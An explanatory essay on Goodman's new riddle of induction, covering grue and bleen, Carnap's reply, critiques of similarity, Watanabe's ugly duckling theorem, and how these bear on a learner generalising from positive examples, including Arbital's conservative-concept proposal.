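# Goodman's new riddle of induction and what counts as the same kind as the examples

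## What is the new riddle of induction?

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science about which patterns in past observations give grounds for expecting more of the same. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) first published it in 1946 and gave it its familiar form in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones, as when a chemist who has tested many pieces of copper expects the next piece to conduct electricity. Goodman showed that any set of observations fits generalisations that contradict one another about unexamined cases. Which generalisation people come to believe depends on the predicates they use to describe their observations. A predicate is a word or formula, such as "green", that is true of some things and false of others. Its extension is the set of things it is true of.

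Learning a kind of thing from examples raises the same difficulty, because the examples belong to a great many kinds at once. A child who has met four dogs has to work out which of those kinds to learn, and so does a computer program given twenty photographs and told to find more like them.

### Lawlike and accidental generalisations

Suppose that a piece of copper conducts electricity. That fact lends some support to the statement that all copper conducts electricity. Suppose also that a man in this room is a third son. That fact rules him out as an exception to the statement that all the men in this room are third sons, but otherwise does not support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) uses this pair to introduce the riddle, and points out that both inferences have the same grammar, going from "this A is B" to "all A are B". The form of the sentences therefore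 cannot explain why the first inference is good and the second is bad.

Philosophers call the statement about copper lawlike and the statement about the men accidental. A lawlike generalisation gains support from its instances and also supports claims about hypothetical cases, such as that this spoon would conduct if it were copper. But even if every man in the room is a third son, nobody would conclude that another man would have been one too had he walked in. These labels sort the clear cases but do not explain the difference between them, and Goodman's point was that this difference is very hard to explain.

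He made the point against Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, two leading logical empiricists who were trying in the 1940s to define confirmation (the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis) with the precision of formal logic. In *A Query on Confirmation*, Goodman (1946) asked them to imagine drawing one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days, up to and including VE day, the end of the war in Europe. Every marble is red, so one expects the hundredth to be red. But let S be a predicate true of a marble if it is drawn by VE day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are also S. By the definitions of confirmation then available, the draws confirm that the hundredth marble will be S, which means that it will not be red.

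To project a predicate is to extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones. Goodman called a predicate projectible when its observed instances support expecting further instances. "Red" is projectible and S is not. These two cases are easy to judge, but Goodman wanted a general rule that would separate projectible predicates from the rest.

### Grue

The 1955 version replaces the marbles with emeralds and S with an invented word, **grue**. For a fixed future time *t*, a thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.

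"Grue" sorts stones by their colour together with the date of their first examination. A grue emerald that a jeweller examined last year is green and will stay green, while one that nobody digs up until after *t* is blue and was already blue in the ground. Readers often take Goodman's definition to describe a stone that turns from green to blue at *t*, but it doesn't require any stone to change colour. In retelling the puzzle, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) added that we must identify the emeralds by something other than their colour. Otherwise "all emeralds are green" might be true by definition, and there would be nothing to learn.

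The conflict then follows in a few steps. The version with a thousand stones comes from Speaks's (2006) lecture notes, *Goodman's new riddle of induction*.

1. A gemologist examines emerald 1 before *t* and finds it green.
2. Whatever someone examines before *t* and finds green is grue, by the first half of the definition. So emerald 1 is grue.
3. The step also runs backwards. If emerald 1 is grue and the gemologist examined it before *t*, the second half of the definition cannot apply to it, so it is green. For stones examined before *t*, "green" and "grue" are true of exactly the same ones.
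4. The same goes for emeralds 2 to 1,000. For every entry in the gemologist's notebook that reads "green", there is an equivalent entry that reads "grue".
5. "All emeralds are green" therefore has a thousand instances and no exceptions, and so does "all emeralds are grue".
6. Emerald 1,001 is one that nobody examines until after *t*. The first generalisation implies that it is green. The second implies that it is grue, and since nobody examined it before *t*, that it is blue.

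Up to *t*, the evidence for the two generalisations is the same, but they cannot both be true if even one emerald remains unexamined at *t*. If instances without exceptions are enough to support a generalisation, then at *t* a thousand green emeralds support the expectation that the next one will be blue.

A definition with "red" or "transparent" in place of "blue" would fit the observations in the notebook just as well and would predict red or transparent emeralds. Goodman claimed that unless a definition of confirmation includes some test for lawlikeness, any data will "confirm" any prediction. He illustrated this claim but did not prove it. Becker (1977) supplied the missing argument in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*.

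Assuming that nature is uniform does not help. Later emeralds would resemble earlier ones if all emeralds were green, but also if all emeralds were grue. Both are uniformities, so we cannot use the assumption to choose between them. According to Speaks, either the argument about green is as bad as the argument about grue, in which case induction is not rational at all, or there is a relevant difference between the two that someone ought to be able to state.

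### Carnap's reply

The first difference most people notice is that the definition of "grue" mentions a time and the definition of "green" does not. Carnap gave a careful form of this answer in 1947, in reply to the marble version. *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics* (MacBride, 2021) sets out the exchange in detail.

Carnap required a language to meet certain conditions before his inductive logic could be applied to it. Its primitive (undefined) predicates must be logically independent of one another and stand for simple properties, which cannot be analysed into simpler ones. The language must also be able to express every purely qualitative property, meaning one that can be stated without naming any particular thing, place or time. Carnap's example was a certain shade of blue. He contrasted these with purely positional properties, such as being at a certain named position, and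 mixed properties, such as being red and not being at that position. He tentatively concluded that all purely qualitative properties are projectible, and perhaps only these. Purely positional ones, he thought, certainly are not, and mixed ones probably are not, though he thought the mixed case needed more work. The marble predicate S is mixed because it names VE day, and by the same test grue is mixed because it names *t*.

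Goodman's answer to this line of thought was a second invented word. A thing is **bleen** if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is green. Between them the four words cover green and blue things in two ways:

| Colour and date of examination | In English | In the other vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Green, examined before *t* | green | grue |
| Green, not examined before *t* | green | bleen |
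| Blue, examined before *t* | blue | bleen |
| Blue, not examined before *t* | blue | grue |

If people grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their ordinary colour words and had never heard of green, we would have to tell them that a thing is green if it is examined before *t* and is grue, or is not examined before *t* and is bleen. Similarly, a thing is blue if it is examined before *t* and is bleen, or is not examined before *t* and is grue. Both definitions match the table. To these people, "grue" is an ordinary colour word and "green" is a contrived one whose definition mentions a date.

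So whether a predicate mentions a time depends on which predicates the speaker started with. A rule is language-dependent if its result changes when someone describes the same facts with different basic predicates. The ban on predicates that mention times is such a rule, because English speakers who follow it project "green", while speakers who start with "grue" project "grue". Speaks turns this point into a dilemma. If the ban covers only words that explicitly refer to a time, it does not exclude "grue", which is a single word with no date in it. If it covers every word that can be analysed into terms that refer to a time, it excludes every predicate, including "green".

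The puzzle does not depend on time either. *A Query on Confirmation* already contained a version in which S is true of a marble if it is red and is not marble 100, or is not red and is marble 100. Carnap's test would also rule out this predicate, since its definition names an individual marble. But the definition can again be reversed, so that a marble is red if it is S and is not marble 100, or is not S and is marble 100.

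Carnap saw that his test could not depend only on which properties a language has simple words for. He ruled that S must not count as primitive "even if there were a simple word for it" in some language. This makes sense only if some properties are absolutely simple, whatever words anyone has for them. Goodman replied in the same year that he could attach no meaning to the idea of absolute simplicity. He thought that asking whether a property can be analysed made sense only relative to a method of analysis, just as asking whether a body is moving makes sense only relative to something else. In 1948 Carnap conceded that he too had "a rather uneasy feeling" about absolute simplicity, and hoped that relative notions could replace it. MacBride reads the episode as a lapse into metaphysics by a philosopher famous for rejecting it. That seems right, because Carnap would have had nothing to be uneasy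 about if he had meant simplicity relative to a language all along.

Carnap's unease does not refute him, but it does show that his reply needs a further premise. The reply fails as a rule that anyone could read off the logic or grammar of a language. It would succeed if some properties were basic in themselves, but that claim needs its own argument. Goodman looked for the difference between green and grue in the history of the words, and preferred the predicate that people had projected more often in the past.

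*How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton 2003) disputes how much the symmetry between grue and green proves. Norton observes that it had long been common knowledge that past patterns may continue in many ways. Goodman added an argument that no account of induction can choose between the continuations, because the two pairs of definitions mirror each other perfectly and any evidence for one continuation must therefore count equally for the other. Norton argues that this reliance on perfect symmetry defeats the argument. His objection concerns what further evidence could do, and it does not affect the narrower result against Carnap, that the form of the definitions cannot distinguish green from grue.

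### The same observations in two descriptions

The choice of description can change the strength of a prediction as well as its content. *A Query on Confirmation* gives another case, which Hempel constructed after a conversation with Goodman and Quine. An unfamiliar machine tosses up one ball a minute, and for ninety-six tosses every third ball is red and the others are not. How confident should an observer be that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red?

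Suppose she records the tosses one at a time. Two thirds of them were non-red and one third were red, so Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's theory of confirmation gives the prediction a degree of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 15 per cent. Suppose instead that she treats each run of three of the same tosses as one object, and has a predicate for objects whose first two parts are non-red and whose third is red. All thirty-two objects she has seen satisfy this predicate, so the same prediction now has a degree of confirmation of 1.

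The second description looks better because it keeps the order of the tosses. But Goodman warned against concluding that an observer should include everything she saw. Even if the ninety-six tosses had followed no pattern, she could have treated the whole sequence as one object, and the hypothesis that the next ninety-six would repeat it exactly would also have received degree 1. A record of every detail would also include the date of each toss, and since dates never recur, nothing in the record could happen again. People select some patterns and ignore others, but in 1946 Goodman thought that nobody had yet stated the criteria they use.

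### How the riddle differs from Hume's problem

The riddle is called "new" to distinguish it from an older problem raised by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who asked what justifies induction at all. Any argument that past regularities will continue seems to rely on past regularities having continued, and Hume concluded that induction could not be justified in the way people wanted.

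Goodman accepted the conclusion and thought it harmless. He compared induction with deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. We justify a deductive argument by showing that it follows valid rules, and we justify the rules by showing that they agree with the deductions we accept, revising either when they conflict. This is circular, but he held that no better justification exists for deduction and that it is unreasonable to demand one for induction. The remaining task is to state the rules of induction, as logicians have done in great detail for deduction. The obvious first rule is that instances support a generalisation, but grue shows that this rule is wrong as it stands.

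The riddle remains even if one rejects this treatment of Hume. Suppose someone answered Hume by proving that reasoning from examined to unexamined cases is legitimate. The gemologist would still not know whether to expect a green stone or a blue one, because both expectations come from reasoning of that kind. Goodman's question is how to choose between two such predictions, and it arises even for someone who does not share Hume's doubt about prediction in general.

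### A learner with positive examples

The riddle also arises without reference to laws or the future. A teacher might give a learner positive examples, which are cases presented as belonging to a concept, and ask it to accept further cases only if they are of the same kind. A thousand emeralds examined before *t* are positive examples of green things and equally of grue things, so a learner that accepts blue emeralds after *t* is still consistent with every example.

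Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, has used a small numerical case to explain how cautious such a learner might be. It appears in Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a list of research problems about a hypothetical, very capable AI system that carries out limited jobs for its users. The teacher has some set of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple concept that fits. So do "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "all primes between 3 and 19", and so does the bare list of the four accepted numbers. To these one can add a numerical cousin of grue, "odd up to 28 and even above it". All five agree with the teacher's seven answers, and they part company on other numbers:

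| Concept | 7 | 9 | 21 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | in | in | in | out |
| Odd numbers between 3 and 19 | in | in | out | out |
| Primes between 3 and 19 | in | out | out | out |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | out | out | out | out |
| Odd up to 28, even above it | in | in | in | in |

The three rejected numbers rule out "all whole numbers", which would otherwise fit, and further answers would rule out more concepts. If the teacher also rejected 30, that would rule out the last concept in the table, but a variant that switches from odd to even above 30 would still fit.

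Yudkowsky proposes that the learner prefer a **conservative concept**, meaning a relatively simple one that covers the examples and includes as few other things as possible. By that standard, "all odd numbers" is too broad. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" includes five numbers besides the examples, while "primes between 3 and 19" includes only three (7, 11 and 17). A bare list of the examples includes nothing else, but Arbital excludes it because it isn't simple.

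Suppose an AI system has seen twenty burritos and has to make another. A concept that fits all twenty may still allow poisonous ones, because nobody thought to include a poisonous burrito and mark it as wrong. If the designers do include one, the system may learn to avoid only that poison. The proposed conservative concept is meant to spare the designers from having to foresee every such case. None of the twenty burritos was poisonous, so a narrow concept around them should exclude poisonous ones, and the system should make a burrito very similar to the first twenty.

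Yet the twenty-first burrito has to differ from the others in some ways. It will be made later and from other beans, perhaps in a different kitchen. The twenty examples also have many things in common besides being safe to eat. If the system starts work after *t*, one of these is that they were all made before *t*. The learner has to treat that feature as irrelevant and the absence of poison as essential, although every example has both. Saying that the new burrito should be similar to the old ones helps only if we already know in which respects.

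The definition's two requirements, narrowness and simplicity, conflict here. A learner that sought only narrowness would settle on the list of examples and never make another burrito. Only the demand for simplicity takes it beyond the examples, and how simple a concept looks depends on the words available for stating it. "Green" is one word in English, but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a longer definition that includes a date. The learner therefore seems to need a stock of predicates before it can look for the simplest narrow concept, and the examples don't supply one. This raises the question of whether anything can determine what counts as "the same kind as these" before someone has chosen the predicates.

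## Can similarity to the examples define the kind?

A learner might do without predicates and judge each new case only by whether it resembles the examples closely enough. A green emerald found after *t* surely looks more like the first thousand than a blue one does, and even an animal without language could notice this. If things resemble each other regardless of how anyone describes them, then the examples determine their own kind and nobody has to choose predicates first.

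Goodman rejected the idea that similarity to the examples can define the kind. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" and argued that it cannot explain seven things philosophers had used it to explain.

### The seven strictures

1. Similarity does not make one thing a picture of another. A girl resembles her twin sister but is not a picture of her.
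2. It does not explain why two marks are the same letter. A small "a" can look more like a "d" than like a capital "A".
3. It does not settle whether two events are performances of the same work, or runs of the same experiment.
4. It does not explain metaphor. We may call a sound soft because it is like soft materials, but every sound is like soft materials in some way.
5. It does not explain which predictions people make from past cases.
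6. Likeness between pairs of things is not enough to define qualities such as red.
7. Similarity is not the same as having properties in common, and nobody can measure it by counting them.

The remark about letters already concerns learning from examples, since it raises the question of how a new mark must resemble earlier a's to be an "a" itself. The best answer Goodman could find was that all a's are alike in being a's, which is only to say that all a's are a's. The same problem arises with repeated actions. Someone who has just swatted a fly and is told "Do that again" may reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the same arm movement. The instruction "Find more like these" also leaves open which similarities matter.

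With prediction, the trouble is the same as with the assumption that nature is uniform: whatever happens, the future will be like the past in some way. Goodman illustrated this with a sketch of dots on a graph, and a few numbers show how it works. Suppose a physicist's first three measurements lie at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and she wants to predict *y* when *x* is 4. The straight line *y* = *x* gives 4. But every curve of the form

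*y* = *x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

also passes through the three points, because the added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3. When *x* is 4, the curve gives 4 + 6*c*, and this can be any number at all, depending on *c*. A reading of 10 would be like the earlier readings in lying on the curve with *c* = 1, just as a reading of 4 would be like them in lying on the straight line. Goodman suspected that the explanation runs the other way, and that our habits of prediction supply our standards of similarity.

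Counting shared properties looks more promising. If two things are similar whenever they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything. If they have to share all their properties, no two things are similar. The natural compromise is that things are more alike the more properties they share, but Goodman replied that any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two. (The proof is short and comes below.)

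Goodman objected to counting only the important properties, or weighting each by its importance, because importance varies with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape, size, colour and material of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination and owner. A small red case bound for Oslo is most like a large red trunk to the bystander, most like any other light bag to the pilot, and most like a black trunk bound for Oslo to someone sorting by destination. Similarly, suppose one glass holds water, another holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water dyed bright red with a drop of vegetable dye. The first two seem the most alike because both are colourless, but someone who wanted a drink would group the two glasses of water together.

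The problem remains even when the comparison is restricted to a single quality. Musical pitches differ only in frequency, and middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave above, but in one way it is more like the higher C.

Goodman compared similarity with motion, which makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. He did not conclude that people should stop talking about similarity, and ordinary conversation usually makes clear which respect they have in mind. But he thought similarity was more problematic than motion, because specifying the respect makes the word "similar" redundant. Adding a frame of reference to "it is moving" completes the statement, but adding a respect to "these two bags are similar" gives "these two bags are similar in weighing ten kilos", which means only that both weigh ten kilos.

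### Can likeness between pairs recover the qualities?

In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), Carnap tried to define qualities using only a relation of remembered similarity between experiences, by a method he called quasi-analysis. If the method worked, a learner could start with only judgements that one experience is like another and work out its predicates from them.

The rule is to find the largest groups in which every two members are alike, and to treat each such group as the extension of a quality. Goodman found two difficulties with it, and four striped bars are enough to show both:

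| Bar | Stripes |
|---|---|
| 1 | red and blue |
| 2 | blue and yellow |
| 3 | yellow and red |
| 4 | red and green |

Two bars are alike if they share at least one colour. Someone who cannot see the colours learns only which pairs are alike. Every pair is alike except bars 2 and 4, so the largest groups in which all pairs are alike are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}.

The group {1, 3, 4} is right, since these are exactly the red bars. But the method misses green, because the only green bar is also red, so green adds no similarity between bars that red doesn't already provide. Goodman called this the difficulty of constant companionship, which arises whenever one quality occurs only where another does.

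The group {1, 2, 3} has the opposite fault, because the method groups bars that have no single quality in common. Bars 1 and 2 share blue, bars 2 and 3 share yellow, and bars 1 and 3 share red, but no colour belongs to all three. Goodman called this the difficulty of imperfect community and illustrated it with three two-coloured discs. In this example the false group also absorbs two true ones, the blue bars {1, 2} and the yellow bars {2, 3}.

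A cleverer rule would not help, because the facts about which pairs are alike fit at least two different sets of colours. If bars 1 and 3 had each been red and orange, bar 2 plain orange and bar 4 plain red, exactly the same pairs would have been alike. No method that uses only those facts can tell which set is the real one. The method could start instead with facts about likeness among three or more things at once. But knowing that three bars are all alike in a single respect already requires knowing that they share a quality, and the method was supposed to identify the qualities.

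Carnap had noticed both difficulties in an unpublished manuscript of 1923, and thought that extra assumptions would deal with them. Hannes Leitgeb (2007) later worked out conditions under which quasi-analysis does recover the original qualities. One of them is that no quality may apply to only some of the things that another applies to. This rules out having both "dog" and "animal", which few learners could accept. Leitgeb also pointed out that Goodman's difficulties arise only for someone who takes the qualities as given and tries to recover them. If similarity is taken as basic instead, the qualities are whatever groups the method produces. That is a fair defence of Carnap's project, but it is little help to a learner who has to find the particular concept a teacher already has in mind.

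### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe proved Goodman's claim that any two things have as many properties in common as any other two. He named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling because it implies that a cygnet has as much in common with a duckling as two ducklings have with each other.

Suppose there are *n* distinguishable objects, and treat every set of them as the extension of a predicate. Each object is either in a given set or not, so there are 2^*n* predicates. Two objects share a predicate when both are in its extension. Each of the other *n* − 2 objects can be in or out, so every pair shares the same number of predicates, 2^(*n* − 2).

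With four objects there are 16 predicates, and every pair shares 4. Let the four objects be the four sorts of stone from Goodman's riddle, with one stone of each sort: green and examined before *t*, green and unexamined, blue and examined, blue and unexamined. The examined green stone stands for the learner's examples. These are the predicates it shares with each of the two unexamined stones:

| With the unexamined green stone | With the unexamined blue stone |
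|---|---|
| green | grue |
| green or examined | blue or examined |
| green or unexamined | green or unexamined |
| green or blue | green or blue |

By this count, the blue stone matches the examples as well as the green one does. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as two cases of one general result.

Nobody believes that all pairs of things are equally alike, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson sets out the choices. One is to question the theorem's assumption about infinity, since the proof above covers only finite collections. But in an infinite universe every pair shares infinitely many predicates, so a simple count still ranks no pair above another. Another choice is to hold that properties are sparse, meaning only a few of the sets correspond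 to real properties. A third is to deny that resemblance is measured by the number of properties things share.

Weighting the predicates is the most flexible way to do this. Suppose "green" and "blue" count for 5 each and every other predicate counts for 1. The examined green stone scores 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 with the unexamined green stone and only 4 with the blue one, so the learner accepts the green stone, as its teacher intended. But if "grue" and "bleen" count for 5 and the rest for 1, the scores swap and the learner accepts the blue stone. Holding that properties are sparse amounts to giving most predicates a weight of zero, and someone still has to say which ones. Unequal weights make one pair more alike than another, and choosing them is the same task as choosing the predicates.

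If we ignore compounds such as "green or examined" and compare the stones only on basic features, the result still depends on the language we use. In English the basic features might be colour and date of examination. The examined green stone then matches the unexamined green one on colour, and matches the unexamined blue one on neither feature. But a speaker who started with "grue" and "bleen" would compare the stones on those words and on the date. For that speaker, the examined green stone and the unexamined blue one are both grue, while the two green stones differ on both features, since one is grue and examined and the other is bleen and unexamined. Carnap's ban on predicates that mention times is language-dependent for the same reason.

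### Quine on kinds

Quine shared many of Goodman's doubts but still thought that similarity explains why people expect green emeralds. In *Natural Kinds* he observed that two green emeralds are more similar than two grue ones would be if only one of them were green. He held that green things, or at least green emeralds, form a kind, and that a projectible predicate is one that is true of all and only the things of some kind.

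Quine applied this idea to Hempel's raven puzzle as well as to grue. A black raven supports the statement that all ravens are black. That statement is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is an instance of the second version, would seem to support it too. Yet nobody would study ravens by looking at leaves. Quine's explanation was that "black" and "raven" are projectible while "non-black" and "non-raven" are not, because the things outside a kind do not usually form another kind. He allowed exceptions within a limited group, such as humans who are not male. This matters for a learner given examples, because the cases it should reject may have nothing in common except that the teacher didn't want them. Poisonous burritos, raw ones and plastic ones are all wrong for different reasons.

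The account depends on what a kind is, and Quine found that kinds and similarity seem to be definable only in terms of each other. One can explain similarity by kinds, so that one thing is more like a second than like a third if it belongs to more kinds with the second. This escapes Watanabe's theorem because only kinds count, and most sets are not kinds. But the obvious way to say which sets are kinds is to say that their members are similar. Quine could not reduce either notion to logic, which he found remarkable given how basic both are to thought and language.

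Quine explained where our sense of similarity comes from rather than defining similarity. He held that a standard of similarity must in some sense be innate. A creature that found all stimuli equally alike could never form a habit, because it would have no reason to apply what it learned from one stimulus to any particular other. Every predicate would count the same for it, as in Watanabe's theorem. Quine took our sense of similarity to be one of our "animal endowments", and presumably a product of natural selection to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature well enough for simple predictions to succeed. It also changes as people grow up, and science eventually replaces much of it with similarities drawn from theory, as when biologists group whales with bats and horses rather than with the fish they look like.

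Natural selection explains why people and other animals share a workable sense of similarity, but it is less clear that it gives anyone a reason to trust that sense in new conditions. Every success that shaped it took place before *t*, and a sense of similarity that grouped things by grue would have served our ancestors just as well. On Quine's account, the choice of predicates also comes from the learner's history rather than from the examples, so a learner without that history has to get its standard of similarity from somewhere else. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, read Quine's essay with this in mind. In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds*, McCarthy (1987) wrote that some philosophical problems have to be solved before AI can succeed, that others have to be evaded, and that Quine's was probably one to evade.

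### What the defenders of similarity concede

Goodman's attack on similarity threatened psychologists more than philosophers, because psychologists used similarity to explain memory, categorisation and learning. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) calls the criticism "potentially very damaging" because people's judgements of similarity are too flexible to be explained by respects that the perceptual system fixes. If the perceptual system did fix the respects in which people compare things, "similarity" would be shorthand for similarity as perception measures it. The paper concedes that Goodman would then be technically right that the perceptual system does the explaining, but says psychologists would not need to be upset.

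Their own answer was that comparing two things helps to settle the respects in which they are similar. In one experiment they showed people an ambiguous shape that could be seen as having three prongs or four. People who compared it with a three-pronged shape often wrote that both had three prongs, while people who compared it with a four-pronged shape often wrote that both had four and that one prong on the ambiguous shape was bent or stunted. So even the features people listed for the shape depended on what they had compared it with. This is good evidence that the respects are less arbitrary than Goodman's examples suggest, since people settle them in systematic ways. But the evidence is about how humans compare things, and a different learner could settle on different respects for the same two shapes.

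Amos Tversky's (1977) model is more exact. It represents each thing by a set of features. If *A* is the set of features of *a*, and *B* the set for *b*, then the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*s*(*a*, *b*) = *θ f*(shared features) − *α f*(features only in *A*) − *β f*(features only in *B*)

Here *f* measures how much a set of features stands out, and *θ*, *α* and *β* are weights of zero or more. Tversky's model can explain why people in experiments typically judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. This would be impossible if similarity were a kind of distance, since distances are the same in both directions. The model gives this result if *α* is larger than *β* and China has more features that stand out, because the features peculiar to China then count for less when North Korea comes first in the comparison.

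The weights can also change with the occasion. If people compare only European countries, being European makes little difference to their judgements, but it begins to matter once someone adds a country from another continent. The formula can also represent what changes from one traveller to the next in Goodman's airport example. A notion can therefore depend on context and still be precise, and to that extent Goodman was too quick to dismiss similarity as a tool for science. But the formula can compare only features that are already in the sets, and "grue" makes no difference to the result because nobody included it.

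Peter Gärdenfors (2000) returned to the idea of similarity as distance, but used separate spaces for colour, sound, time, taste and so on, with the context determining which of them matter. Within a space, similarity can help to define properties, because each case can be grouped with the typical case nearest to it. So Goodman was wrong if he thought that similarity could play no part in fixing properties. But similarity again depends on the dimensions and the measure of distance that the space already has. A space with hue as a dimension puts green stones together regardless of when they are examined, while a space built on grue would not.

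Hahn et al. (2003) proposed another measure, on which two things are more alike the simpler the change needed to turn a representation of one into a representation of the other. They thought that successful theories are the best answer to critics who call similarity vague. That seems reasonable for psychology, where the aim is to predict what people will say, but someone still has to decide which changes count as simple. An English speaker has to change both the colour and the date to get from the examined green stone to the unexamined blue one, while a speaker who uses "grue" has to change only the date.

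Some philosophers make a bolder reply. They agree with Goodman that anything is similar to anything if respects as contrived as grue are allowed, but they distinguish these from genuine respects. Their favourite example is colour. Blue is more like yellow than like purple in countless contrived respects, but it is genuinely more like purple, and this does not seem to depend on who is comparing them or why. If there are genuine respects, the examples and the world together might fix the kind without depending on anyone's choice of words. This claim goes beyond the psychologists' models and has much in common with David Lewis's view that some properties are natural in themselves.

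Its defenders still have to say what makes a respect genuine, which is difficult for colour. *The inscrutability of colour similarity* accepts that nobody has found the familiar similarities among colours in physical descriptions of how surfaces reflect light, but argues that colours could still be physical properties. A learner with only those descriptions could measure every surface accurately and still not find that blue is closer to purple than to yellow. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, went further and denied that there is a well-defined class of natural kinds, although he accepted that some classifications are more natural than others. Even this weaker claim would help the learner with its emeralds if it could tell which of two classifications was more natural.

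## What does the narrowest fitting concept depend on?

A learner that cannot tell genuine similarities from contrived ones might try to be cautious. It could accept a new stone only if every predicate that fits all its examples also fits that stone. It would then seem not to need to decide whether "green" or "grue" is the right predicate.

The narrowest concept that fits the examples depends on which predicates the learner can consider. It is the set of things that satisfy all of those predicates that are true of every example.

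The four stones that illustrated Watanabe's theorem are enough to test the rule. They are green-before, green-after, blue-before and blue-after, where "after" means that nobody examines the stone before *t*. The learner has one example, green-before.

| Predicates the learner admits | True of the example | Narrowest concept |
|---|---|---|
| green, blue | green | green-before, green-after |
| grue, bleen | grue | green-before, blue-after |
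| green, blue, grue, bleen | green, grue | green-before |

The example and the rule are the same in every row. But a learner with the English colour words accepts the green stone, a learner with "grue" and "bleen" accepts the blue one, and a learner with all four words accepts nothing new.

Admitting more predicates in order to be fair to all of them does not help, because each extra predicate either leaves the narrowest concept unchanged or shrinks it. Even an ordinary predicate can shrink it. A learner that admits "green", "blue" and "examined before *t*" also accepts only green stones examined before *t*, since the last phrase is true of its example. A thousand more green stones examined before *t* would not change the table. One green-after stone would eliminate "grue" and let the learner with all four words accept every green stone, but nobody can supply that example before *t*.

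### What caution guarantees

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of concepts it can consider. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) use two other standard terms in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*. The version space is the set of hypotheses in the class that contain every example, and the closure of the examples is the intersection of those hypotheses. The closure is therefore the same as the narrowest concept in the table.

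A cautious learner, which accepts only cases in the closure, never accepts a wrong one if the teacher's concept is in the hypothesis class. That concept contains all the examples, so it is also in the version space, and everything in the closure belongs to it. Now suppose the learner gets a random sample of positive examples and is scored on positive and negative cases drawn from the same source. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) point out in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that any class some learner can learn in this setting can also be learned by outputting the closure.

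Neither result helps the gemologist. The guarantee holds only if the class contains the right concept. If the teacher means "green" but the learner's class contains only "grue" and "bleen", the learner wrongly accepts blue-after even though it followed the rule. The result about success assumes that the examples are a fair sample of all the positive cases, but examples that all date from before *t* are not.

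The narrowest fitting concept also depends on which ordinary measurements the learner uses. Suppose one burrito holds 100 grams of beans and 100 grams of rice, and another holds 200 grams of each. A learner that sets one range for beans and another for rice will accept any burrito with 100 to 200 grams of each, including one with 100 grams of beans and 200 of rice. A learner that records the total filling and the difference between beans and rice will reject that burrito. It accepts only equal amounts, because the difference is zero in both examples. Each learner could calculate the other's measurements from its own, and neither pair of measurements is contrived.

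Whether a narrow concept is a good one also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) describes a school that publishes the test score it requires for admission. Students just below the score can study and reach it, so a cutoff that is slightly too high does little harm, while one that is too low admits students who are not ready. A burrito maker is in a similar position if rejecting a good recipe wastes an hour and accepting a poisonous one kills someone. But this argument only supports leaning towards rejection, and doesn't determine which of the two ranges above is the cautious one to use.

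Arbital's conservative concept has to be simple as well as narrow, but the closure may not be simple even when every hypothesis in the class is. Suppose each hypothesis is everything on one side of some straight line. The intersection of all such regions that contain a given set of points is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them, and it can have as many corners as there are points. A learner that has to answer with a single straight line must either accept something outside that shape or leave out an example. Sharma and Sun cite a theorem of Balas Natarajan's for the general case, which says that a learner can stay inside a class and never accept a wrong case only if the class meets two conditions. It must have finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many points its hypotheses can divide in every possible way. And for every set of examples, some hypothesis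 in the class that fits them must lie inside all the others that do.

Where no such smallest hypothesis exists, a learner can sometimes limit the risk of error by choosing at random among several hypotheses that fit, provided that each doubtful case belongs to only a few of them. Ben-David and colleagues found classes that can be learned this way but not without randomness. For one class, the later paper proves that the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, do not settle whether a learner without randomness exists. It is therefore much harder to find a narrow concept within the class than to find a narrow concept of any kind.

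### A learner without bias

The problem may come from starting with a short list of predicates. A learner could avoid favouring anyone's vocabulary by counting every set of stones as the extension of some predicate, but it would then accept only the example. Eight of the sixteen sets of stones contain the example, and one of those eight contains nothing else, so the intersection of the eight is the example alone.

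If the learner instead accepted a stone when most of the eight sets included it, the vote would be tied for every unseen kind of stone, because green-after, blue-before and blue-after are each in exactly four sets. For every set that leaves out green-after, another differs only in including it, and both contain the example. The same pairing works after any number of examples and rejected cases, so the vote on an unseen stone is always tied.

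*The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) argues that a machine learner without inductive bias can only repeat what it has already seen. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one concept to another when both fit its examples. Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem counts the concepts that any two objects share, and the same count applies here, with the example as one of the two objects.

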